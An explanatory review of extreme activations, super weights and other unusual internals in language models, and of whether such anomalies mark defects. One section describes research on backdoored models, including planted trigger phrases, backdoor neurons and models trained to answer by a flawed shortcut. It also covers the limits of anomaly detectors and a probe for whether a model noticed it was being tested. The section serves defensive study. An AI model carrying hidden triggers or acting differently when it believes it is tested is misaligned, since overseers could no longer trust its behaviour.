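# When unusual neural network internals are essential rather than defective

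## What counts as unusual inside a neural network, and why is it taken as a warning?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's parameters, or weights, and they are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. The numbers the network computes along the way for a particular input are its activations. Researchers can read all of these numbers, but nobody can say what most of them are for.

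A few activations in a language model are thousands of times larger than the rest. Some neurons output zero on almost every input, and occasionally an input puts a network into an internal state unlike any it reached on reference data. Researchers who search AI systems for faults or planted misbehaviour often start from such anomalies and treat them as warnings. How reliably they indicate a problem is an empirical question, and understanding the evidence requires some terminology.

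### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it holds a hidden state, a vector with typically a few thousand entries, or dimensions. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, write the step as

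h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1))

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ and F is that layer's computation. Since layers add and do not overwrite, a value that an early layer contributes persists until a later one cancels it. This running sum is the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel: the output of any component can affect any component further on.

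A layer has two kinds of component. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on each token separately and contain thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. Attention heads carry information from one token to another. The five models that Li and Subramani studied have two to four billion parameters, 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks, and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

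An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token up to that point. The inner product of query and key, suitably scaled, is a score called the attention logit, z. The softmax function converts the logits into shares:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The attention shares are positive and always sum to one, so the model distributes all of its attention even when no earlier token is relevant. In many models, much of it goes to the first token, which carries little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

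Transformers also rescale the hidden state before using it, a step called normalisation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides every entry by the root mean square of all entries, so one enormous entry shrinks the others. If a hidden state has 4,096 entries, all of size 0.2 except one of size 2,600, the divisor is about 41 instead of 0.2, and the ordinary entries end up about 200 times smaller than they would without the large entry.

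Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. LLaMA2-7B, an older model from Meta, scores 5.47 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, roughly the uncertainty of guessing among five or six equally likely tokens.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to get around this. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, give its standard form:

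f = σ(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here x is a vector of the language model's activations, f is a much longer list of non-negative numbers, σ is a nonlinear function and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training pushes x̂ towards x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for something a person can name.

### Taking a part out

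Researchers use ablation to find out what a part of a network does. They replace the part's output with something uninformative and measure the change in accuracy or perplexity. The choice of replacement matters more than one might expect.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, and it can push the model far from its usual range of activations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that because all components share one residual stream, zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter. The measured damage then overstates the component's importance. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over some reference data, which removes whatever varies from input to input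 and keeps whatever is constant.

Mean ablation usually does less damage than zeroing, but not always. In image networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing did significantly less damage than substituting the mean, plausibly because units in such networks output zero much of the time anyway. The two methods can also give opposite results for the same part of a network. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four huge activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model collapsed. Setting the same four to their averages changed almost nothing, so the model depends on those values being present but hardly at all on how they vary.

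A further complication is that removing almost anything costs some performance. Li and Subramani therefore compare each ablation with the ablation of a random set of parts of the same number and type. They define necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the parts in question) / accuracy of the intact model

If a model scores 80% intact, 70% without the random set and 30% without the parts under study, those parts have a necessity of 0.5. The random set is a useful control. On a Boolean logic task, the same heads and blocks recurred across examples, but their necessity was low.

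### Four senses of "unusual"

A part or a state is only ever unusual by comparison with something, and the literature uses at least four comparisons.

The simplest way for an activation to be unusual is to be very large. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. The largest one they list for LLaMA2-7B is 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2.

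A component can be unusual because it activates very often or very rarely. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than a tenth of tokens, which is odd in a tool designed for rare activation. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) identifies "backdoor neurons" by their low activation on ordinary inputs. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

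Influence can also be concentrated in very few parts of a network. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied GAPERON, a family of language models whose developers had planted a trigger of three Latin words that switches the output from English to French or German. When the researchers copied activations, one attention head at a time, from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one, at most ten heads had an effect that stood out.

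Lastly, the computation on one input can deviate from the computation on trusted examples. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a defender who has a trained model and a trusted set of inputs on which it behaves normally. The defender must decide whether the output on a new input comes from the same mechanisms or from ones absent in that set. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) gives a concrete example, a detector that records how the hidden state changes from each layer to the next and compares those changes with the ones on 200 clean examples. The detector gives the most weight to deviations in dimensions where clean inputs barely vary.

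Size, frequency and concentration describe parts of a network, while deviation describes a case, meaning one input and what the network did with it. Something unusual in one sense may be normal in another. Massive activations are unusually large, but they keep nearly the same value whatever the text, so a detector that compares a model's activations with those recorded on trusted inputs should not flag them.

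### From anomaly to suspicion

The strongest form of the assumption is that harmful behaviour leaves a statistically abnormal trace inside the network, so an abnormal trace marks a defect, which one may cut out or block. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), comes closest to stating this in full. It says that backdoors "ultimately manifest as anomalous structures in latent representations", such as an over-responsive neuron or a cluster of odd embeddings, and that a defender can repair the model by removing or neutralising the components responsible.

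Other researchers hold parts of this view. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) hypothesize that anomalous examples produce statistical outliers in a network's behaviour. Min and colleagues treat a disrupted layer-by-layer pattern as a sign of "derailment", whatever the cause. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) apply the idea in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They flag prompts on which a suspect model's activations differ from those of a reference model that they matched to the suspect model on harmless text.

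It is reasonable to treat unusual internals as a warning, because a backdoor is useful to an attacker only if it stays dormant on ordinary inputs. Its trigger therefore has to set off some computation that ordinary inputs do not. Keenan and colleagues add that a hidden mechanism that leaves normal performance untouched must rely on directions in which the parameters can change without affecting that performance.

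But this argument gives a reason to expect only that misbehaviour looks odd inside the network, not that whatever looks odd is misbehaviour. A defender who deletes or blocks whatever is odd relies on both claims. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes treating backdoor examples as outliers as the prevailing view, then disputes it. If a tennis ball is pasted onto a photograph of something else, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, may well answer "tennis ball", even though nobody tampered with the training data. An attacker who does this is exploiting the feature that recognises tennis balls. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature, and many features that matter for accuracy occur in only a few training examples.

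Most defenders make a weaker claim. Abbasi and colleagues recommend inspecting activations for triage and to guide deeper analysis or repair, and they warn that runtime detectors can misfire on legitimate but unusual inputs. An early detector, *NeuronInspect* (2019), looks for the output label that an attacker has targeted. It measures how far each label's score lies from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation, and a value above 2 means a "high probability" that the label is the target. Its separate measures gave occasional false alarms, so it combines them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says only that acting for abnormal reasons "may be a sign of suspicious behavior". Keenan and colleagues want flagged cases examined further.

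Paul Christiano, then at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed flagging outputs that arise for abnormal reasons. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* treats a flag as a reason to shut a system down and retrain it, but acknowledges that a model may behave anomalously on innocuous inputs and normally on outliers. Anthropic was similarly cautious in its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. It used a probe to look for internal signs that the model had registered a conversation as a test. The probe was noisy, and the company put more confidence in a result when a second method, which summarises activations in words, flagged the same transcript.

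### Unusual, important, harmful

The assumption links three logically separate properties: being statistically unusual, being important to the behaviour people want, and being harmful. Each can be present or absent, and all eight combinations occur, at least on a reasonable reading of the evidence.

| Unusual? | Important? | Harmful? | Example | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | No | Massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
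| Yes | Yes | Yes | The tennis-ball feature, which serves one image class among a thousand | Khaddaj and colleagues |
| Yes | No | Yes | Neurons that respond to a trigger and rarely to clean inputs | *Expose Before You Defend* |
| Yes | No | No | Certain dense latents whose ablation barely alters the model's uncertainty | Sun, Stolfo and colleagues |
| No | Yes | Yes | Ordinary language heads that a planted trigger also uses | Lasnier and colleagues |
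| No | Yes | No | MLP blocks that serve many unrelated tasks | Li and Subramani |
| No | No | Yes | A faulty answering rule that detectors hardly pick up | Johnston and colleagues |
| No | No | No | Activations of about median size | Sun, Chen and colleagues |

Some of these entries need qualification. The GAPERON triggers are harmless by design and stand in for an attack. They use only a few heads, which do ordinary work. The faulty rule comes from an experiment in which Johnston and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one set of names and by a flawed shortcut when it contained another. Llama 3.1 8B learned the shortcut for questions about city populations and sentiment, but detection was poor on both. Nobody ablated the shortcut, but the experiment's design implies that correct answers do not need it.

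In this report, a part of a trained network is *essential* if removing it measurably worsens wanted behaviour. It is *defective* if removing or repairing it ends unwanted behaviour and leaves wanted behaviour intact. Testing either claim requires an intervention, because statistics about the part's size or frequency can't show what would happen after one. A part that is essential in one network might be unnecessary in a network trained differently. Many parts, such as the median-sized activations, are neither essential nor defective. A part can also contribute to harm without being defective in this sense. Lasnier and colleagues warn that naively ablating the heads that a trigger shares with normal language use could degrade the model's general capabilities.

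Removing part of a network and flagging a single case also go wrong in different ways. Fine-Pruning, a repair method that Abbasi and colleagues describe, deletes neurons that are disproportionately active on suspected trigger inputs and then briefly retrains the network. It often works, but if it deletes the wrong neurons, the network does worse on every later input that needed them, and only tests of wanted behaviour will reveal the loss. The detector of Min and colleagues leaves the network unchanged and replaces only the flagged answer with a safe fallback message. The harm from its errors is measured by the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it blocks, which averaged 12 to 16% across the four models in the backdoor tests. Much of this is by design, because the threshold is set at the 90th percentile of scores on clean examples, so about one in ten harmless prompts is flagged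 even without an attack.

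## What happens when the most extreme values are removed?

Researchers can test directly whether an enormous value inside a language model is a fault by deleting it and running the model again. They have done this with single activations, whole dimensions of the hidden state and individual parameters. In some models, deleting one number out of billions reduces the output to gibberish, while in others, deleting values that look just as extreme changes almost nothing.

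### Massive activations, outlier features and super weights

A massive activation is a single number, at one token and in one dimension. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. When they ran short sentences through LLaMA2-7B, a hidden state held about 40,000 activations, of which at most four were massive. These were in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Over 100 longer texts, the two largest averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of only 141 and 83, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. Massive activations appear after layer 2 and keep nearly the same value until layer 30. LLaMA2-13B has two, both at the first token, in dimensions 2100 and 4743. Mixtral-8x7B also has them on words that carry little meaning, such as "and" and "of", and its largest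 is 7,100.

Newer models also have these extreme values. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, measured 24 recent checkpoints and found that 20 meet the criterion. The peaks ranged from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a peak of 7,968 but does not meet the criterion, because the median at that token is 13.9, which makes the ratio only 574. The cut-off is a convention, and a value just below it may behave the same as one just above.

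An outlier feature is a whole dimension that is large at many tokens. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) classify a dimension as an outlier feature if its magnitude reaches 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the tokens. That threshold is large compared with an ordinary activation but far below 2,600. Sun and colleagues applied this definition to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features, respectively. None of these dimensions held massive activations.

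In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define a super weight as a single parameter whose removal ruins a model. Each model they list has between one and six, all in the last matrix of an MLP block and mostly in early layers. Super weights are connected to massive activations. The super weight of LLaMA2-7B writes to dimension 2533 and that of LLaMA2-13B to dimension 4743, and Sun and colleagues had already found massive activations in both dimensions.

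| | What it is | Criterion | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Massive activation | One activation at one token | Magnitude above 100 and about 1,000 times the median | About 2,600 in LLaMA2-7B, where the median is 0.2 |
| Outlier feature | One dimension, across many tokens | Magnitude of 6 or more in 25% of layers and at 6% of tokens | Six dimensions in a model with 6.7 billion parameters |
| Super weight | One parameter | Removal worsens perplexity by orders of magnitude | Row 3968, column 7003 of a matrix in layer 2 of Llama-7B |

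Super weights are defined by the effect of removing them, so they matter by definition, and the discovery was that such weights exist. Massive activations and outlier features are defined by their size, so someone has to remove them to find out whether they matter.

### Setting four numbers to zero, or to their average

Sun and colleagues did the first such test on massive activations. They ran the model up to the layer where the values first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B, layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B), replaced them with fixed numbers, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), web pages (C4) and books (PG-19), and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

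| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-7B | Intact | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Intact | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
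| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

An accuracy of 37% is no better than guessing, which would score about 40% on this mix of two-choice and four-choice questions. As a control, the researchers also zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop.

The model fails completely when the massive activations are set to zero, but does just as well when they are set to their means. The means came from 100 sequences of general text, so they hold no information about the passage being processed. The model was therefore not using these activations to pass on anything about the passage. It depends on a constant of about the usual size, which acts like the fixed term b in y = Wx + b. Mean ablation alone would have wrongly suggested that massive activations are unimportant, and zero ablation alone that they carry vital content.

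The experiment included only two replacement values, so it doesn't show how far the constant could shrink before the model fails. The control matches the number of activations zeroed but not the size of the disturbance. Zeroing a median activation changes the hidden state by 0.2, while zeroing a massive one changes it by up to 2,600. Normalisation adds to the disturbance because removing the huge entry shrinks the divisor, so the ordinary entries at that token enter the next block some 200 times larger than in training. Part of the collapse may therefore come from later layers receiving inputs unlike any they were trained on, rather than from the loss of something useful in itself.

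The distinction hardly matters if these values are deleted from a finished model, because the model stops working either way. It matters more for whether a network could be trained to work without them.

### The same test on other models

Sun and colleagues ran the test on two closely related models. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated it on 18 models and found massive activations in all but OLMo-2-7B. They ran each model with and without the special token that marks the start of a text. The perplexities below are for WikiText with that token included.

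| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean | Effect of zeroing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 | Collapse |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 | Collapse |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 | Collapse |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 | Moderate harm |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 | Moderate harm |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 | Slight harm |
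| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 | Almost none |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 | Almost none |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 | None |

Owen and colleagues call a massive activation "detrimental" when *suppressing* it does damage, which can easily mislead readers. Their finding that not all massive activations are detrimental means that some models can lose them without harm. The ones that LLaMA-2-7B cannot work without are highly detrimental by this definition.

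The original finding that massive activations behave as constants holds up very well, since setting them to their means left WikiText perplexity practically unchanged in every model. The finding that they are essential does not generalise. It holds in LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, but in OPT-6.7B the activations are just as conspicuous and are neither essential nor, on this evidence, defective.

Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator that separates harmful deletions from harmless ones. The damage varies within a model family and doesn't simply rise or fall with model size. Zeroing raises perplexity from 6.88 to 172 in Gemma-3-4B, but only from 9.79 to 10.21 in the smaller Gemma-3-1B and hardly at all in the larger Gemma-3-12B. They did find a weak tendency for deletion to do more damage where the values rise sharply in the first few layers, stay flat through the middle and drop sharply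 at the end, as in LLaMA-2-7B. Gemma-7B is an exception, because its largest activations spike in the last layer and yet zeroing them is catastrophic.

The extreme values may also matter in some of the models where deleting them seemed harmless. The researchers deleted the values only once, in the layer where they first appear. In Falcon-2-11B, the values grow in several steps through the middle layers, so later layers might rebuild them, and the small loss would then reflect an incomplete deletion. Perplexity on ordinary text could also miss damage to other abilities.

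The start token is very important in the Gemma family. Without it, Gemma-7B has no massive activations, and its perplexity on WikiText rises from 6.40 to about 300 million. This fits the idea that the model depends on a constant stored at that token, but it is weaker evidence than deleting the activations themselves, because removing the token also makes the input unlike the model's training data.

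### Removing whole dimensions

Researchers had met a version of this problem two years before Sun and colleagues, while trying to make models cheaper to run. Quantization, a common way to save memory, stores numbers at lower precision, for instance as whole numbers between −127 and 127. The largest absolute value in a group sets the scale. If it is 60, one step is about 0.47 and every value between about −0.24 and 0.24 is rounded to zero, so a single outlier can erase the information in other values in its group.

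Dettmers and colleagues found that outlier features began to ruin 8-bit models at about 6.7 billion parameters. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outlier features rose from 65% to 100%, and the share of affected tokens rose from 35% to 75%. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlying values, all in the same six dimensions.

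Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier features to zero, which affected at most seven dimensions in any model. Perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%, and the average share of attention that went to the most-attended token fell from about 40% to about 20%. Zeroing seven randomly chosen dimensions instead raised perplexity by 0.1% and lowered that attention share by at most 0.3 percentage points. The researchers therefore kept the outlier dimensions at 16 bits and stored everything else at 8. In a model with 13 billion parameters, this gave a perplexity of 12.45, the same as the uncompressed model, compared with 16.48 for a comparable method that stored the outliers at 8 bits too.

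Comparing against random dimensions makes this a good test of whether outlier features matter, but it doesn't show what they contribute, because zeroing a dimension removes any constant part along with any part that varies with the text.

A more recent case comes from LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found a single dimension in this model, number 3848, that stays extremely large at every token through the first half of the layers. At its peak, it is about five times as large as the next largest dimension. Because it is large at every token, it resembles an outlier feature more than a massive activation.

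When the researchers pruned this one dimension, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 83 percentage points to zero. The pruned model answered a question about the price of drinking glasses by repeating the word "buy". Pruning the largest dimension of Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional model of nearly the same design, lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Both figures come from a small subset of the problems, but sampling error is very unlikely to explain a fall to zero.

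The evidence from Conzelmann and colleagues does not support their conclusion that conventional models of this size have no comparable fragility, because they did not prune the most extreme values in the conventional model they tested. They pruned dimension 291 of Llama-3.1-8B, but Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, locate that model's massive activations in dimensions 788 and 1384. Sun and colleagues had also already broken conventional models by changing as few as two numbers.

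Deleting the dimension can't settle whether it is "a harmful artifact" of LLaDA's training or does useful work, and Conzelmann and colleagues leave the question open. The dimension is essential to LLaDA-8B as trained, but it could still be a quirk of that one training run. The rest of the model is unusually expendable. When the researchers stored the weights of LLaDA and Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits each, LLaDA lost 1.8% on the mathematics problems and Llama lost 64.7%.

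### Removing a single weight

Yu and colleagues made the smallest possible deletion, setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero. They compared the effect with that of zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than the single weight.

| Llama-7B | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 70.11% |
| Without the super weight | 1,211 | 764 | 35.14% |
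| Without 7,000 other large weights | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.22% |
| Without the super weight, massive activation restored | 721 | 476 | 50.09% |

Removing the super weight shifts probability from meaningful words to very common tokens. It makes "the" about twice as likely, the full stop five times as likely and the comma ten times as likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

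The last row of the table shows a test of whether the super weight matters only because it produces a massive activation. Pruning the weight shrinks that activation by 75%. Restoring the activation by hand recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the rest of the damage must come from the weight's effect on other tokens. Yu and colleagues also tried strengthening the super weight. Moderate amplification improved accuracy very slightly, which would be unexpected if the weight were a defect.

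Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion on ten models. In five of them, they deleted super weights at already known positions, and all five models collapsed. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B and from 9.48 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and became infinite in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For the other five, they had no known positions, so they deleted the two largest weights in the relevant matrices. This had no effect. Perplexity stayed at 11.96 in Llama-3.2-1B and at 12.21 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, even though the largest weights in the Qwen model (1.20) exceed those in OLMo-1B (0.83).

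This result shows that a weight's size does not reveal whether it is a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues present it as evidence for the broader claim that the super weight effect is not universal. However, they did not search the five unaffected models with the method Yu and colleagues use to find super weights, so those models may or may not have them. Yu and colleagues run one prompt through the model and look for a layer in which both the input and the output of the last MLP matrix contain a spike. The positions of the two spikes give the column and row of the super weight.

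The results also show that multiple-choice tests can understate the damage. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, yet its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option science questions, fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model gets a question right if it gives the correct option a higher probability than the other three, and a model that can no longer write a sentence may still do this tolerably well. Similarly, Llama-7B without its super weight still scored 59.9% on PIQA, where guessing between two options gives 50%. But on LAMBADA, where it had to produce the last word of a passage itself, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

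Training only a model's highest-ranked weights can harm its performance, as deleting them can. When Subramanian and colleagues trained OLMo-1B further this way, its accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing, whether they trained 100 weights or 8,192. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64.2%, although that comparison is based on a single run.

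One set of results does not fully agree with the others. In most recent models, an MLP block multiplies two vectors entry by entry and then passes the product through a last matrix, which contains the super weights. Raman and colleagues zeroed the massive values either just before or just after this matrix. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing them before the matrix raised WikiText perplexity from 6.94 to 7.15, while zeroing them after it raised perplexity to 21,601. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, but neither change had much effect on GPT-2. Raman and colleagues take this to mean that most massive activations can be removed safely.

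That is puzzling, because the matrix has no other input, so removing the spike before it should also remove the spike it produces. Yet deleting the spike after the matrix is much worse. A report that massive activations are harmless to remove therefore means little unless it specifies the step at which they were removed. Raman and colleagues' "mean" condition, which also caused collapse after the last matrix, does not contradict Sun and colleagues either. Raman and colleagues substituted the average of all values in the block's output, which is close to zero, rather than the massive activation's usual value.

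Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* finds that importance is similarly concentrated at this larger scale, with a very small group of experts that are pivotal to the computation.

### Effects on resistance to attack

Perplexity and accuracy measure performance on ordinary inputs, but a component could also affect how a model handles adversarial inputs. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that massive activations make a network harder to fool with tiny, deliberately chosen changes to its input.

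Their argument is geometric. A simple neuron with weights w and bias b is off on one side of a boundary and on at the other. The distance from a hidden state x to that boundary is

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If one entry of x is very large and the neuron's weight on that entry is not close to zero, that entry dominates the numerator and the distance becomes large. A small change to the input then cannot move the state across the boundary, so the neuron does not switch and the network's output changes smoothly. The proof covers fully connected networks with residual connections, but not attention or normalisation, both of which matter in a transformer.

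The researchers then zeroed the four or six largest activations in three small models and, for comparison, the same number of randomly chosen activations. They measured accuracy and consistency, which is the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, whether or not they were right.

| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT Tiny (images) | None | 71.88% | 39.84% |
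| ViT Tiny (images) | Largest 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% |
| ViT Tiny (images) | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | None | 63.48% | 59.38% |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | Largest 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% |
| Small GPT (Shakespeare) | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% |
| Pythia 160M (general text) | None | 41.21% | 6.64% |
| Pythia 160M (general text) | Largest 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% |
| Pythia 160M (general text) | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% |

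Removing the most extreme values has a large effect on the small GPT, and deleting the same number of values at random does not have the same effect. In the larger Pythia 1.4B, resistance to attack also rose during training at about the time the massive activations appeared. If the explanation is right, trimming these values to tidy up a model could make it easier to attack.

The evidence for that is still thin. Pythia 160M had almost no resistance to attack to begin with. In both language models, the attack altered the numerical vectors that represent the tokens, which is different from rewording a prompt. The main problem is that accuracy fell along with consistency in all three models. A badly damaged network may change its answers under attack simply because it has low confidence in all of them. Setting the activations to their means would help distinguish this effect from a specific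 loss of resistance, because that substitution left ordinary performance intact in the models studied by Sun and colleagues and by Owen and colleagues.

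## How and why do language models produce these extreme values?

Deleting massive activations shows that some models depend on them. Researchers now understand fairly well where these values come from, but disagree about what a model gains from them. An MLP block near the start of the network writes the values into the hidden states of a few tokens, they persist through the middle layers, and one or more blocks near the end cancel them.

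### An early block writes the values and a late block cancels them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They count attention and MLP blocks separately, so Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers, has 64 blocks. In that model, the first token's hidden state stays in its normal range until the 4th block, the MLP block of layer 2, which they call a step-up block because it adds values in the thousands to a few dimensions. Later blocks also write to those dimensions, but their contributions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the large values hardly change. The 62nd block, a step-down block, then adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the hidden state to its normal range.

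Other models follow the same pattern with small variations. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 blocks, the 14th steps up and the 70th and 72nd step down. Qwen2.5 14B has one step-up block and four step-down blocks. The cancellation is a reason to doubt that the values are a numerical accident, because training could hardly have produced a late block that subtracts the right amount from the right dimensions unless the values reliably reached that block.

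### Why a single block can produce such large numbers

Most recent models build their MLP blocks from gated neurons. Let h be the normalised hidden state that enters the block. Neuron i compares h with two learned vectors, gᵢ and uᵢ, and outputs

zᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·h) × (uᵢ·h)

where SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ). This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (5 becomes 4.97) and shrinks large negative ones to almost nothing (−5 becomes −0.03). The block's last matrix, D, which contains any super weights, combines the neurons, so the output in dimension k is

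yₖ = Σᵢ Dₖᵢ zᵢ

For the tokens that acquire massive activations in Llama 2 7B, SiLU changes its inputs only a little, so Sun, Canziani and colleagues drop it from the formula. Each neuron then multiplies two linear functions of h:

yₖ ≈ Σᵢ Dₖᵢ (gᵢ·h)(uᵢ·h)

In the dimensions that hold massive activations, a few entries of D are exceptionally large, and the vectors gᵢ and uᵢ of the corresponding neurons point in nearly the same direction. If s is the vector of length one in that direction, the sum reduces to

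yₖ ≈ λ(s·h)²

where λ collects the constants. In matrix terms, the quadratic form has one eigenvalue, λ, that is far larger than the others, and s is its eigenvector.

RMSNorm gives h a length of √d, where d is the number of dimensions. (It also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which this derivation folds into the next matrix.) Since s has length one, s·h = √d cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. Therefore

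yₖ ≈ λ d cos²θ

In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a token whose hidden state is unrelated to s has a cos²θ of about 1/4,096, so its output is about λ. A token with a cosine of 0.9 has an output of 0.81 × 4,096 × λ, or about 3,300λ. With a linear neuron, the outputs for the same two tokens would differ by a factor of only about 58.

The formula also explains some patterns in where the values appear. Few dimensions have a large λ, so few dimensions spike. The dimensions that spike have nearly the same s, so they spike together, in proportions that depend only on their λs.

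The gated design makes this amplification efficient, but it can also happen without gating. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens. The largest activation was 3,818 in the standard version and 3,369 in a version with an older, ungated MLP block. It was 688 in a version with a single linear layer in place of each MLP block, and 637 in a version with attention blocks only. In these last two versions, the extreme values built up gradually over many layers.

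### Why the first token and the full stops

Almost any token acquires massive activations if it comes first in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in that position, and 31,887 acquired them. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text.

The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention share of exactly one. The softmax therefore has no effect, and the attention block applies the same linear map to the first token in every prompt. In trained models, this map turns the token's hidden state towards s. The hidden states of full stops and line breaks turn towards s in a similar way. Their embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) line up with RMSNorm's learned weights, which makes them unusually large after normalisation. Many early heads at these tokens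 then attend mostly to the token itself, so the model processes a full stop in the middle of a text much as if it came first.

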